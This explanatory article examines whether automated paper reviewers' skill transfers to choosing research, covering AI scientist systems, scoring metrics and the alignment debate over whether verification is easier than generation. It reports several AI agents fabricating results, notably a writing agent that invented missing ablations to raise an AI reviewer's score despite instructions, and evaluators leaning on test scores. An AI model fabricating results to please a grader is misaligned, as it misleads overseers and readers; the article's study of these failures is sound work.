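# Does skill at judging finished papers carry over to choosing what to research?

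## Judging a finished paper and choosing what to research

In peer review, researchers assess one another's work, usually so that a journal or conference can decide whether to publish it. The reviewer reads a paper whose experiments are done, scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection. Researchers also have to assess work that nobody has done yet, as when a doctoral student picks a thesis topic, a grant panel divides a budget among applicants, or a laboratory decides which ideas get time on its computers. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, now do some of both jobs. An automated reviewer is a language model prompted or trained to score a finished paper as a conference reviewer would. Some AI scientist systems include an automated reviewer alongside language models that propose ideas, run experiments and write papers with little human help.

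Retrospective judgment is judging work whose results the judge knows or can read. Prospective judgment is judging an idea, an experiment or a problem before any results exist. If skill at the first carries over to the second, which is called transfer, a laboratory could check a judge on old papers and then let it choose new projects. This would be useful mainly because retrospective judgment is easier to test. Conferences release thousands of papers with their reviews and decisions, and a judge can be tested on those. To test prospective judgment properly, someone has to run the experiments, including those the judge advised against.

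Some of the skill seems likely to carry over, since both tasks draw on knowing which methods have failed before and what a fair comparison looks like. How much carries over is unclear, because reviewers also rely on a paper's results, which don't exist yet when someone is choosing what to research.

### One idea at three stages

In an invented example, a research group trains a small language model further on medical text and notices that it has become worse at arithmetic. Their open question is why training on one subject damages skill in another, and whether this can be prevented without much extra computation. Some weeks later they have an experimental plan. During the medical training they will mix in a few of the model's old training examples, picking those on which its errors have grown most. The plan names three models, five tests, a budget, and a rival method that mixes in the same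 number of old examples at random. The group then executes the plan by writing the code, running the experiments and reporting the results in a finished paper. The picked examples preserved 93% of the original arithmetic score and the random ones 91%, and on the largest model the two methods tied.

| Stage | What a judge can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | The subject, the reasons it might matter, earlier attempts by others | Any method, its cost, whether a useful answer exists |
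| Experimental plan | The method, the rival method, the tests, the budget, mistakes in the design | Whether the method works and by how much, what will go wrong in the code, what the group will change on the way |
| Finished paper | The measured results, how they vary across models, whether the claims match them, the quality of the writing | Failed runs that the group left out, what else the budget could have bought, how much others will use the work |

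A reviewer who gives a paper a middling score because the gain is only two points has judged it well, but she hasn't shown that she could have predicted that gain. From the plan alone, she would have had to guess it from the argument for the method, which would be the same whether the gain turned out to be two points or twenty. The paper's results also depend on execution as well as the idea, since a bug could have spoiled the results of a good plan and a patient group could have gotten good results from a poor one.

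NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, tells its reviewers to give results a lot of weight. Reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 6. The top overall score requires "exceptionally strong evaluation", while weak evaluation is among the listed grounds for a 2. To assess quality, reviewers check whether theoretical analysis or experimental results support the claims. To assess significance, they consider whether the results matter to the community and whether others are likely to build on the ideas. This last judgment is a forecast of how people will receive results that the reviewer has already read. NeurIPS also has a category for high-risk ideas with preliminary results, but it still asks for strong support for the claims.

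More than 300 journals offer to review studies at the planning stage, using a format described on the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page. Reviewers assess the question and the methods before the authors observe any outcomes. The journal then accepts the study in principle and may not withdraw because of the results, only for failures such as departing from the agreed protocol. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain that the format splits review in two to blind the evaluation to outcomes, because knowing the outcome distorts it. If they are right, results add to a reviewer's evidence and also affect how she judges the question and the design.

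### Three choices that share a name

Research taste is the usual name for judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. The term covers choices that require quite different knowledge.

The narrowest is the choice between two methods when the goal is fixed. The judge only has to predict which method will score higher, which in the example means predicting whether picked examples will beat random ones. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) define the goal with a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). The judge reads descriptions of two ideas and predicts which will win on more of the benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) calls much the same task "comparative empirical forecasting".

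Deciding which of several proposals to fund is a wider choice. Suppose three groups respond to the question about lost arithmetic. One wants to mix in old examples, another wants to freeze part of the network during the new training, and a third wants to find out which internal components change, without building a remedy. No single test ranks these proposals, so a funder has to weigh the cost of each, its odds of success, and what anyone would learn if it failed. Grant reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) do this routinely. NIH asks them to consider how important the research is, how rigorous and feasible the methods are, and whether the applicants have the expertise and resources to carry it out. Under NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, they also give an overall impact score, which is explicitly a forecast of how likely the project is to have a "sustained, powerful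 influence" on its field.

The group also has to choose which question to ask. Perhaps it should leave lost arithmetic alone, because next year's models will not have the fault, or because a duller problem is holding up more people. The judge has no list of candidates to rank, and the best one may be a question that no one has written down. Its value also depends on what people would do with an answer. A judge that can only rank the documents it receives can make at most part of this choice.

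Reviewing a paper is most like choosing among proposals. Both involve judging a detailed document about a question somebody else chose, and the criteria nearly match, with significance and quality on the conference form corresponding to importance and rigour on the grant form. But a proposal has to be judged on planned work instead of results. Reviewing is also somewhat like choosing between two methods, because much of a reviewer's effort on an empirical paper goes into checking that one method really beat another, though she can see which one won in the paper's results. Reviewing is least like choosing a question, because a reviewer may call the paper's question unimportant but never sees the questions the authors passed over.

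### How much transfer is enough?

The claim that a judge's skill "transfers" can be modest or very ambitious. The modest claim is that the judge's scores on plans predict results. To test this, researchers must carry out every plan in a batch the judge has scored, then compare the results with the scores. If they carried out only the plans the judge favoured, they would not learn whether the rejected ones were any worse.

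A stronger claim is that selecting plans by those scores works better than a cheap alternative, such as picking at random, picking the least expensive plans, or running a one-day pilot of each. The judge then works as a selection filter, which uses scores to decide which candidates go on to the next stage. Scores that predict results may still fail this test. For example, a judge might reliably recognise hopeless plans but rank the rest no better than chance. Its scores would predict results across the whole batch, but they would not help a laboratory whose researchers already weed out the hopeless plans in five minutes. A fair comparison must also include the cost of running the judge.

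The most ambitious claim is that training a generator of ideas on the judge's scores yields better research. A judge used this way is called a reward model. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) train a generator this way in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, and Wen and colleagues suggest the same use for their own system. More can go wrong here than when the judge is only a filter. A judge that overrates mathematical notation loses a little accuracy when it ranks plans that people wrote without the judge in mind. But a generator trained on that judge's scores is rewarded directly for notation, so it may learn to fill its plans with it, and the judge would then be scoring plans unlike any its developers tested it on.

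A good record on finished papers does not by itself establish even the modest claim. Each step up needs its own test.

### What testers compare a judge with

Testing a judge requires a reference label, meaning a record of which items really were better. Every label in use is a proxy for research quality and misses part of it.

Acceptance decisions are the most plentiful. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) used decisions from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, for its automated reviewer. But a decision is only a yes or no, and two committees can disagree about the same paper. Decisions also exist only for ideas that somebody carried out, wrote up and submitted. They leave out plans that failed and were never submitted, which are the ones a judge of plans is supposed to catch.

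Reviewers' ratings are more detailed than a yes-or-no verdict but have most of the same faults. Wen and colleagues also object that critiques of novelty, excitement and presentation often have little to do with whether an idea works. When reviewers rate plans, they are forecasting, so a judge's agreement with their ratings shows only that it makes similar forecasts.

Citations reflect how the field later responds to a paper. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years. In practice, they pair papers from the same field and year and label the one with significantly more citations as better. They acknowledge that some papers are recognized late and that careful matching cannot remove every bias. *TastyBench*, an early-stage research update, equates skill at choosing good projects with skill at predicting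 citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, but says that this proxy may well be flawed. People also cite a paper partly because of what it found, so a judge that predicts citations from an abstract containing the findings is still judging finished work, even though it is making a forecast.

Testers can collect experts' preferences even for plans that nobody has run. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) do this in *TASTE* for research on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. They argue that human judgment has to serve as the truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify. Their experts score proposals from 1 to 5, and a pair enters the benchmark only if a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. These labels don't show whether the experts were right. Keeping only the clear cases also removes the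 close calls, which may be where a funder most wants help.

Measured results come closest to what a laboratory wants to know, at least when the goal is fixed. Wen and colleagues take them from published papers, pair ideas only within the same paper so that the conditions match, and discard ties. These results don't measure importance, since a method can outperform others at something nobody needed. They also reflect how well each idea was carried out. And because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to its rivals, a judge can gain points by guessing which of two ideas is newer, unless the testers guard against this.

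### Reading the scores

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. If a conference accepts 30 of 100 papers, a judge that rejects everything is right 70% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. The documentation for *balanced_accuracy_score*, a function in the widely used code library scikit-learn, defines it as the average of the recall on each class, where recall is the share of items in a class that the judge gets right. The judge that rejects everything has 0% recall on accepted papers and 100% on rejected ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. A judge that is right about 18 of the 30 accepted papers (60%) and 56 of the 70 rejected ones (80%) has a balanced accuracy of 70% and a plain accuracy of 74%. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports both kinds of figure side by side, and it is easy to compare one judge's plain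 accuracy with another's balanced accuracy by mistake.

Correlation suits scores and rankings. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Suppose a judge ranks five plans A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the experiments put them in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four plans are one place off, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the usual formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. That is high by most standards, but a laboratory that followed the judge's ranking and had money for only one plan would have funded A and missed B, the best plan.

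Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item the reference label marks as better. The same five plans form ten pairs. The judge gets two pairs wrong (A against B and D against E) and eight right, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models complicate this, because their answer can depend on which item they read first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the remedy of showing the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Testers then use the two answers in different ways. Wen and colleagues and Tong and colleagues apply the both-orders rule, which counts an answer as correct only if it is correct in both orders. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25% and always picking the first item scores 0%.

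A judge that can reliably answer 40 pairs in 100 and guesses at random on the other 60 scores about 70% when it sees each pair in one order, because half of its guesses are right. Under the both-orders rule it scores about 55%, because it guesses right in both orders on only a quarter of those 60 pairs. A score of 55% under this rule can therefore reflect real skill, but a judge with no skill can score nearly as high. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer description gives the same answer in both orders, so it scores 50% if length is unrelated to quality. Baig and colleagues instead average over the two orders, which keeps the expected score from guessing at 50% and would bring the first judge back to about 70%.

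## Finding where an AI scientist system uses its reviewer

An AI scientist system's automated reviewer usually doesn't help decide what the system researches. Readers can check this in the developers' paper by following the candidates from the first idea to the last manuscript and finding each point where their number falls. At each point, the reader should note what produced the score, what information went into it, and what happened to the candidates that lost. Some scores have no effect, because the system records them and then continues with every candidate.

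The system also saves less the later it drops a project, because more of the work is already done. Dropping an idea avoids all of its experiments, and dropping an experiment early avoids whatever work would have followed from it. Dropping a finished manuscript saves only its readers' time.

### A reviewer at the end of the line

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners built the system described in *The AI Scientist*. The system starts from a template, a small working program that a person has written for one type of experiment. A language model reads the template and one or two example ideas, then proposes about 50 more. It writes a description and an experimental plan for each idea, and scores its own proposals for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

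Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system and found that it made no further use of the three scores. Only the yes-or-no novelty label from the literature search affected what happened next. In their run, the system labelled all twelve ideas "novel", including two they had supplied as examples and knew were not entirely new. It also gave that label to micro-batching, a well-known training technique.

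The surviving ideas go to a coding assistant, which runs up to five experiments for each and gets up to four more attempts when the code fails. An idea drops out at this stage only if its experiments never run successfully. The system then writes a paper, and in the last step a reviewer running on OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the text, scores it by the NeurIPS guidelines and recommends acceptance or rejection.

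*The AI Scientist* reports how many ideas survived each step of research on diffusion models, which generate images and other data. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the underlying model, the system started with 51 ideas. The literature search for novelty removed two, failed experiments removed eleven, and the other 38 became papers. With GPT-4o, it again started with 51 ideas and lost ten to the search, 24 to failed experiments and one at the writing stage, which left 16 papers. Neither run dropped an idea because a judge thought it unpromising. These models are old, and a newer one would probably write code that fails less often, but that would only let more ideas become papers.

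One of the system's ideas was to give a diffusion model two parallel branches, one for overall structure and one for detail. The system rated the idea 9 out of 10 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty. The reviewer later gave the finished paper a 5 and recommended rejection. The developers acknowledge that language models tend to overestimate ideas like this. The overestimate didn't lead to any extra experiments, since the system would have run them whatever the scores were.

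The design does let reviews influence new ideas, because the prompt for proposing an idea can include earlier ideas and the review scores of the papers they led to. But in the published runs, the developers generated all the ideas first, without waiting for reviews, so that they could run the projects in parallel. They noticed no drop in the average review score. If the reviewer's feedback had been improving the choice of ideas, removing it should have lowered the scores. However, the comparison was informal, and the scores came from the same reviewer whose feedback had been removed.

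A filter at this point saves no experiments, because they have already been run. The 38 papers from the Claude run averaged 3.82 on a scale where accepted NeurIPS papers average about 6, and the whole run cost about $250. Discarding all but the best paper would not have reduced that cost or moved money from bad ideas to good ones. The filter could still have kept weak papers out of an archive or spared people from reading them, which is useful when a system can write hundreds of papers a week.

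### Tree search puts another judge in the middle

The successor system, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), does more of its judging during the experiments. It drops the template and has the model begin with something like a paper's abstract or a grant proposal. The model can query Semantic Scholar while still forming the idea, so the search can change the idea as well as eliminate it.

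The system then organises its experiments as a tree. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its plan, code and results, and its branches lead to revised versions. The tree grows in four stages: a working prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which test how much each component of a method contributes. The system marks a node as buggy if its code crashes or if a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, finds a fault in its plots, such as missing labels. It sometimes goes back to repair a buggy node. A language model chooses which working nodes to extend, based on their performance figures, training behaviour and plots. After each stage, an evaluator selects one node, and the next stage grows from that node alone.

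This judge comes closest to research taste of any in the pipeline, because its choice determines which experiment the system runs next. But it chooses among versions of one idea, and it already has each version's results. The research group with the lost arithmetic would be doing something similar if it tried several ways of picking old training examples for an hour each and continued with whichever looked best. Searching the tree could not have led the group to study something else.

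*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes both the template-based version and the tree search. In the tree search, OpenAI's o3 proposes the ideas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o guides the choice of nodes to extend, and o4-mini reviews the papers. GPT-4o, which steers the experiments, is given different instructions and material from o4-mini, so validating o4-mini on conference papers does not validate GPT-4o's choices in the tree.

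The developers used the paper reviewer to compare versions of the whole system. It gave higher scores to papers from newer underlying models and from runs with more nodes. These scores can help a developer decide which model to install or how much computing time to allow, but the reviewer still never chooses which idea to research.

The developers submitted three generated manuscripts to an ICLR workshop, a smaller meeting attached to the conference with a lower bar for acceptance. They gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They made the final choice based on whether the idea fit the theme, whether the code implemented it correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. They note that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a greater total cost.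 They are right, and an early filter is useful because it avoids the cost of producing those other papers. But because people selected the three papers submitted to the workshop, those papers may be better than what the system usually produces.

One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted if the developers had not withdrawn it, as they had planned to do with any AI-generated paper. It tested whether a penalty during training would help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. The workshop had asked for negative results, and its reviewers liked the paper partly for reporting one. Because a useful report on a failed method can get a positive verdict, such verdicts would be misleading training data for a judge meant to predict which methods will work.

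*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* lists naive or underdeveloped ideas among the system's common failures. The system can automatically discard ideas that resemble earlier work, but the paper describes no automated step for filtering out naive ones.

### What the developers tested their reviewers on

The best-known figure for the 2024 reviewer is 70% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. The developers tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022. The human figure comes from an experiment at NeurIPS in 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, so the people and the model judged different papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* uses the same human figure and acknowledges that the comparison is inexact. It reports tests of its own reviewer on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and, separately, on papers from 2025, whose decisions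 were too recent to be in the model's training data.

| Reviewer and papers | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Accepted papers it rejected | Rejected papers it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 73% | 52% | 17% |
| 2024 reviewer, its own verdict, ICLR 2022 | 60% | 70% | 76% | 4% |
| 2024 reviewer, accepting from a score of 6, ICLR 2022 | 65% | 66% | 39% | 31% |
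| 2026 reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 65% | 17% | 45% |
| 2026 reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 63% | 17% | 52% |

The reviewer reached 70% accuracy in a setting where it rejected about three quarters of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Rejecting every paper in the test would have scored 59%. When the developers replaced the reviewer's own verdict with a fixed threshold, its balanced accuracy rose to 65%, close to the 66% for humans, but its plain accuracy fell to 66%. Neither setting achieved both 70% accuracy and 65% balanced accuracy.

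The 2026 reviewer makes the opposite mistake. It rejects few of the papers that the conference accepted, but accepts about half of those that the conference rejected. Its balanced accuracy is still near the human figure because that measure weights the two kinds of error equally. But for a laboratory with expensive experiments and plenty of good ideas, letting through half of the bad candidates could be worse than losing some good ones.

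The 2024 reviewer's scores also correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.18, compared with 0.14 between two individual human reviewers. The developers take this as a sign that the model agrees with the average reviewer better than reviewers agree with one another, but the comparison favours the model because averaging smooths out some of the quirks of individual reviewers, making the score easier to match.

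A newer reviewer, built by Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) in *AppliedScientist*, does much better. It searches about a million papers for related work before giving a verdict. On 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, its scores had a correlation of 0.571 with the average human rating, and it matched the conference's decision 76.2% of the time. When they ran the same reviewer on a different language model, the figures fell to 0.48 and 67.2%, so developers who swap the model need to validate the reviewer again.

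Beel and colleagues tested the 2024 reviewer on ten human-written papers, five accepted and five rejected. It rejected nine. They report that four of these nine were accepted papers, but also that the one paper it accepted had been rejected by people. These statements can't both be true, because if the reviewer accepted a rejected paper, all five accepted papers must be among the nine. It matched the human decision on six papers if the first statement is right, and on four if the second is.

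Ten papers are too few to estimate accuracy, but the result is less surprising given that Beel and colleagues appear to have used the reviewer's own verdict, which also rejected most accepted papers in the developers' test. Perhaps more worrying, the reviewer missed serious faults in the seven papers that the system had written for them. It rejected all seven, often with the fair criticism that the experiments used one small dataset, but it missed the made-up numbers and the experiment that never varied the setting it was supposed to test, which were among the faults Beel and colleagues had found by hand.

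None of these tests shows whether a reviewer can select ideas. In every case, the reviewer read a finished paper, and the people whose verdicts served as the reference label had also read the results. A reviewer could score 66% by reading results tables well or by recognising promising questions, but only the second skill would help a laboratory choose what to try. To distinguish the two skills, someone would have to test the reviewer without showing it the results.

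### Choosing among results after the fact

The judge in the middle of a tree search can see experimental results, so it matters which results it relies on. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit a model, the validation data to choose between versions, and the test data only once, to measure how well the chosen version works. If they choose by test score instead, the reported score will be too high. Suppose five versions are equally good and each test score is off by about one point at random. The highest of the five scores will, on average, be about 1.2 points above that version's true performance.

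Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether AI scientist systems make this mistake. For each of 20 projects, they collected five finished candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. The tree-search system picked the top candidate in 82% of 200 trials. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The system now picked that candidate 31.5% of the time. It picked the one with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%.

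Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, was less affected. It chose the top candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and the bottom one 10% of the time, up from 1%. These results show that the tree-search evaluator relied heavily on the test score, but not how often either system goes wrong in practice, since real candidates will rarely have results that conflict so sharply. If much of a judge's apparent skill comes from following the test score, there is little reason to expect that skill to carry over to experiments that haven't been run and so have no score.

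Luo and colleagues also looked at a choice made before any experiment. They had the tree-search system propose 1,000 ideas for a made-up classification task and choose four of 20 datasets for each. The datasets had random code names, so the only clue to their difficulty was the best score that earlier methods had supposedly achieved on each. When the system could see those scores, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, where the earlier scores were highest, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Only about a third of the ideas named any datasets, so this result covers at most part of the system's planning.

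Someone reading only the finished paper would have trouble noticing this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to check projects for four kinds of fault, including selection by test score. Half the projects had the fault in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it could read only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it could also read the code and the logs of the whole process. For selection by test score alone, the figures were 53.5% and 70%. The researchers had planted some of the other faults, and naturally occurring ones may be easier or harder to find.

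This is also a problem for anyone who wants to learn about ideas from finished papers. A paper that reports the luckiest of many attempts looks much like a paper whose idea worked the first time. A reviewer will credit both for the result, and a judge of ideas that learns from those reviews will mistake luck for a merit of the idea.

### Feeding reviews back into the research

Some developers use the reviewer for more than scoring finished papers. In the system that Vats and colleagues built, it guides revisions. Starting with 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers and their code, an AI agent ran new experiments and rewrote each paper over five rounds, with a new review after each round to guide the next. The system's reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best version of each an average of 6.53. Scores from a separate Stanford reviewer, which played no part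 in the revisions, also rose, from 5.50 to 6.15. Some of both gains may be luck, since choosing each paper's highest-scoring version favors versions that happened to score well. But revising without reviews helped much less, so the feedback probably helped.

The reviews mainly improved execution. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in experiments, evidence or writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. This is partly because Vats and colleagues told the agent to keep each paper's central contribution and to record a criticism as unresolved if answering it would mean changing that contribution. The result is weak evidence of how well the reviewer judges ideas, because the agent had to keep the central contribution even when an objection to it was correct.

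Some evidence suggests that the reviewer's objections were sound. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 criticisms of ideas that remained in the final reviews. Fourteen cited earlier work, and all 23 of the cited papers existed, were relevant and supported the objection. A reviewer can check whether an idea has already been published without seeing any results, so this skill seems among the most likely to transfer. It could also matter quite often. Vats and colleagues used a language model to sort a sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, and found that 35% were rejected because of the idea's novelty or significance, and another 17% because of both the idea and its execution. A reviewer might have caught some of these problems before anyone ran an experiment, though significance often depends on the results. The AI scientist system's reviewer raised its objections after the work was done, and each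 set of revisions cost about another $65.

Feedback can also lead a system to satisfy the reviewer without improving the research. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. An AI reviewer comments on the system's drafts. When the reviewer criticized the ablations as insufficient, the writing agent often invented the missing ones, and the review score went up. Instructing the agent not to invent results wasn't enough to stop it. Giving it a clear summary of the real results helped more, but some fabrication remained. The reviewer couldn't detect the fabrication because it was given the paper but not the experiment files.

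For this reason the developers didn't leave the final choice to a reviewer. The system wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers. DeepReviewer, an automated reviewer, gave them an average score of 5.30. One author who knew the field checked the papers, results and code, and picked one from each group of six. These three averaged 5.75, so the author and the reviewer agreed to some extent. But in one group the author picked a paper that scored 6 over two that scored 6.25 and 6.50. The two higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims, so choosing by review score alone would have put forward a less reliable paper.

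No reviewer helped choose which ideas this system tried. Miyai and colleagues report that it proposed about ten for each starting paper. People removed some, others failed to beat the original method in experiments the system ran, and one succeeded. Experiments are a better test than a reviewer's opinion, but they are expensive and can give false results. In one project the coding agent repeatedly found apparent improvements that came from processing the test data in a way an expert would have recognised as invalid.

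CycleResearcher goes further and trains the writing model on the reviewer's scores. According to Vats and colleagues, a companion model called CycleReviewer scores generated papers. The developers use these scores to pair better papers with worse ones, then train the writing model to prefer the better ones. This makes the reviewer a reward model, and it can influence ideas because a paper's score depends partly on its idea. But the score also depends on the writing and the claimed results, and it doesn't show how much each part contributed. CycleResearcher also runs no new experiments while it refines its papers, so a higher score can't come from a better measurement.

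### Judging before the experiments

Google's AI co-scientist, which Miyai and colleagues describe as a system for collaboration between people and AI, compares hypotheses in tournaments. This judging happens early enough to avoid unnecessary experiments. But a tournament shows only which hypotheses the judge prefers, not whether they do better than the others when tested.

DeepScientist treats research as Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses easily computed predictions to choose which resource-intensive experiment to run next. Model scores therefore help decide which ideas the system tests. Miyai and colleagues cite its developers' report that about 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, or about one in 240. That rate counts every idea the system proposed, including those it never tested. It helps explain why developers want to filter ideas before running experiments, but it isn't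 evidence that the filter worked. To find out whether the scores helped, one would have to test a random sample of the ideas the system passed over and see whether they succeeded less often than the ideas it chose.

Other developers have begun to build judges specifically for choosing research. These include research preference models, which compare experiments nobody has run, and the Scientific Judge, which Tong and colleagues train on citations. In systems that have a reviewer for finished papers, the reviewer influences ideas only indirectly or not at all.

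| System | What judges the ideas | What judges the experiments | What judges the papers | Does the paper reviewer choose ideas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Scientist* | The model that proposed them, but only the literature search discards any | Whether the code runs | GPT-4o reviewer | Not in the published runs, though the design lets its scores inform new ideas |
| Yamada and colleagues | Literature search while the idea takes shape | Language model that sees the results, plus a check of the plots | Human reviewers at a workshop | No |
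| *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* | Literature search, plus people for the workshop papers | GPT-4o and an evaluator in the tree search | o4-mini reviewer, plus human reviewers at the workshop | No, it compares versions of the system |
| Miyai and colleagues | Literature search and people | Measured performance against the original method | AI reviewers, with an author making the final choice | No, its comments change the drafts |
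| Vats and colleagues | Nothing, since the idea is fixed | The revising agent | AI reviewer with literature search | No, it guides revisions |
| CycleResearcher | CycleReviewer, through the papers that contain them | No new experiments during refinement | CycleReviewer | Indirectly, by training the writer |

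## Checking whether "judging is easier than producing" covers the choice of a problem

Automated reviewers seldom choose research ideas, but a general argument supports letting them do so. People can usually recognise good work more easily than they can produce it, so a judge that recognises good papers might also recognise good research choices. The generator-verifier gap is the difference between how well a person or model can produce good answers and how well it can recognise them. Much of the debate about this gap comes from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, because some alignment researchers hope to hand much of their work to AI and check the results.

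### The argument in four steps

Put together from several writers, the argument runs like this:

1. In most fields, checking a piece of work takes much less effort than producing it.
2. Research is one of those fields.
3. People who can check research can therefore hand its production to AI systems, and can train those systems on the outcome of the checks.
4. Choosing what to research is part of research, so whoever can check research can also check the choice.

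Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives varied examples of easy checking. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and employers assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. For research, he points to NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take twelve. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, which makes the 77% less impressive. The committees were also judging finished papers.

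Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, makes the broader claim about research and development that in practice "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, as Christiano understands him, doubts that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. For that reason, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's view is probably wrong and certainly overconfident. He offers his claim as a summary of experience and doesn't argue for it at length.

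Wei's law, from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He cites Google's AlphaEvolve, which works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. A program can measure each attempt, so the system can try many solutions and keep the best.

None of the three states the last step of the argument outright. Leike comes closest when he writes that choosing projects better could by itself make alignment research much more effective. But he adds that this is the part of the work he would least like to entrust to models whose alignment is in doubt. That concern is about the models' motives, not about whether a choice of project is easy to check. His examples don't settle the second question, because in most of them the judge can see how things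 are turning out.

### What the checker has in hand

Anyone can check a solved sudoku by confirming that each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, however many wrong attempts the solver made. Formal mathematical proofs are similar, since a program can check that each line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. In both cases the checker needs only the rules and the finished puzzle or proof.

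Checking a sudoku solution or a proof doesn't help anyone choose a problem. The rules of sudoku don't show which puzzles are worth solving, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether the theorem is trivial or important.

Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking a solution to a hard competition problem takes only a quick comparison, and good test cases let a programmer check code without reading it. Results help someone judge a finished paper in much the same way, but someone judging the plan doesn't have them yet.

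Leike leaves open how much easier evaluating is than producing when the evaluator gets no feedback from the real world. He asks whether checking a piece of code is still easier than writing it if the checker isn't allowed to run it, and suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could sometimes be easier. He has in mind code that may be dangerous to run, but someone judging an experimental plan is in much the same position, because the experiment hasn't been run.

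Some things are harder to judge than to produce. In Wei's example, it takes seconds to propose a diet of bison and broccoli and years to find out whether it is good for people. Many research ideas are like this. A good idea is much harder to propose than just any idea, so the fair comparison is between thinking of a good idea and recognising one. If recognising it means running the experiment, that may well take more work than thinking of it.

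Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on. Here is how three tasks measure up:

| Condition | Solving a sudoku | Choosing the method that will score higher | Choosing a question to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Mostly, once the benchmark is fixed | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, someone has to run the experiment | No, it can take years |
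| People can check many answers at once | Yes | As many as their computers allow | Hardly, since each question needs people to pursue it |
| The check tracks quality closely | Exactly | Fairly well, apart from bugs and luck | Loosely, since much depends on who takes up the question |
| The check can rank answers | No, a grid is right or wrong | Yes, by score | Rarely, since nobody pursues most of the rejected questions |

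If Wei's law is right, developers should find it easier to train models to choose between methods than to choose questions. The law gives little reason to expect that a model trained to choose between methods will also be good at choosing questions.

### Are easy checks a biased sample?

Wentworth, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that the general rule that checking is easier than producing rests on a biased choice of problems. Computer scientists often take their intuition from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier than solving for these problems, but that doesn't show it is easier for others. His counterexample concerns programs that eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

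A commenter on the post extends this to everyday work, arguing that people tend to outsource jobs they can check, so those are the jobs they think of. The commenter also argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. Another commenter replies that nobody could write papers either if a single error were fatal. That is a fair point, and catching a good share of the faults is often enough when delegating work.

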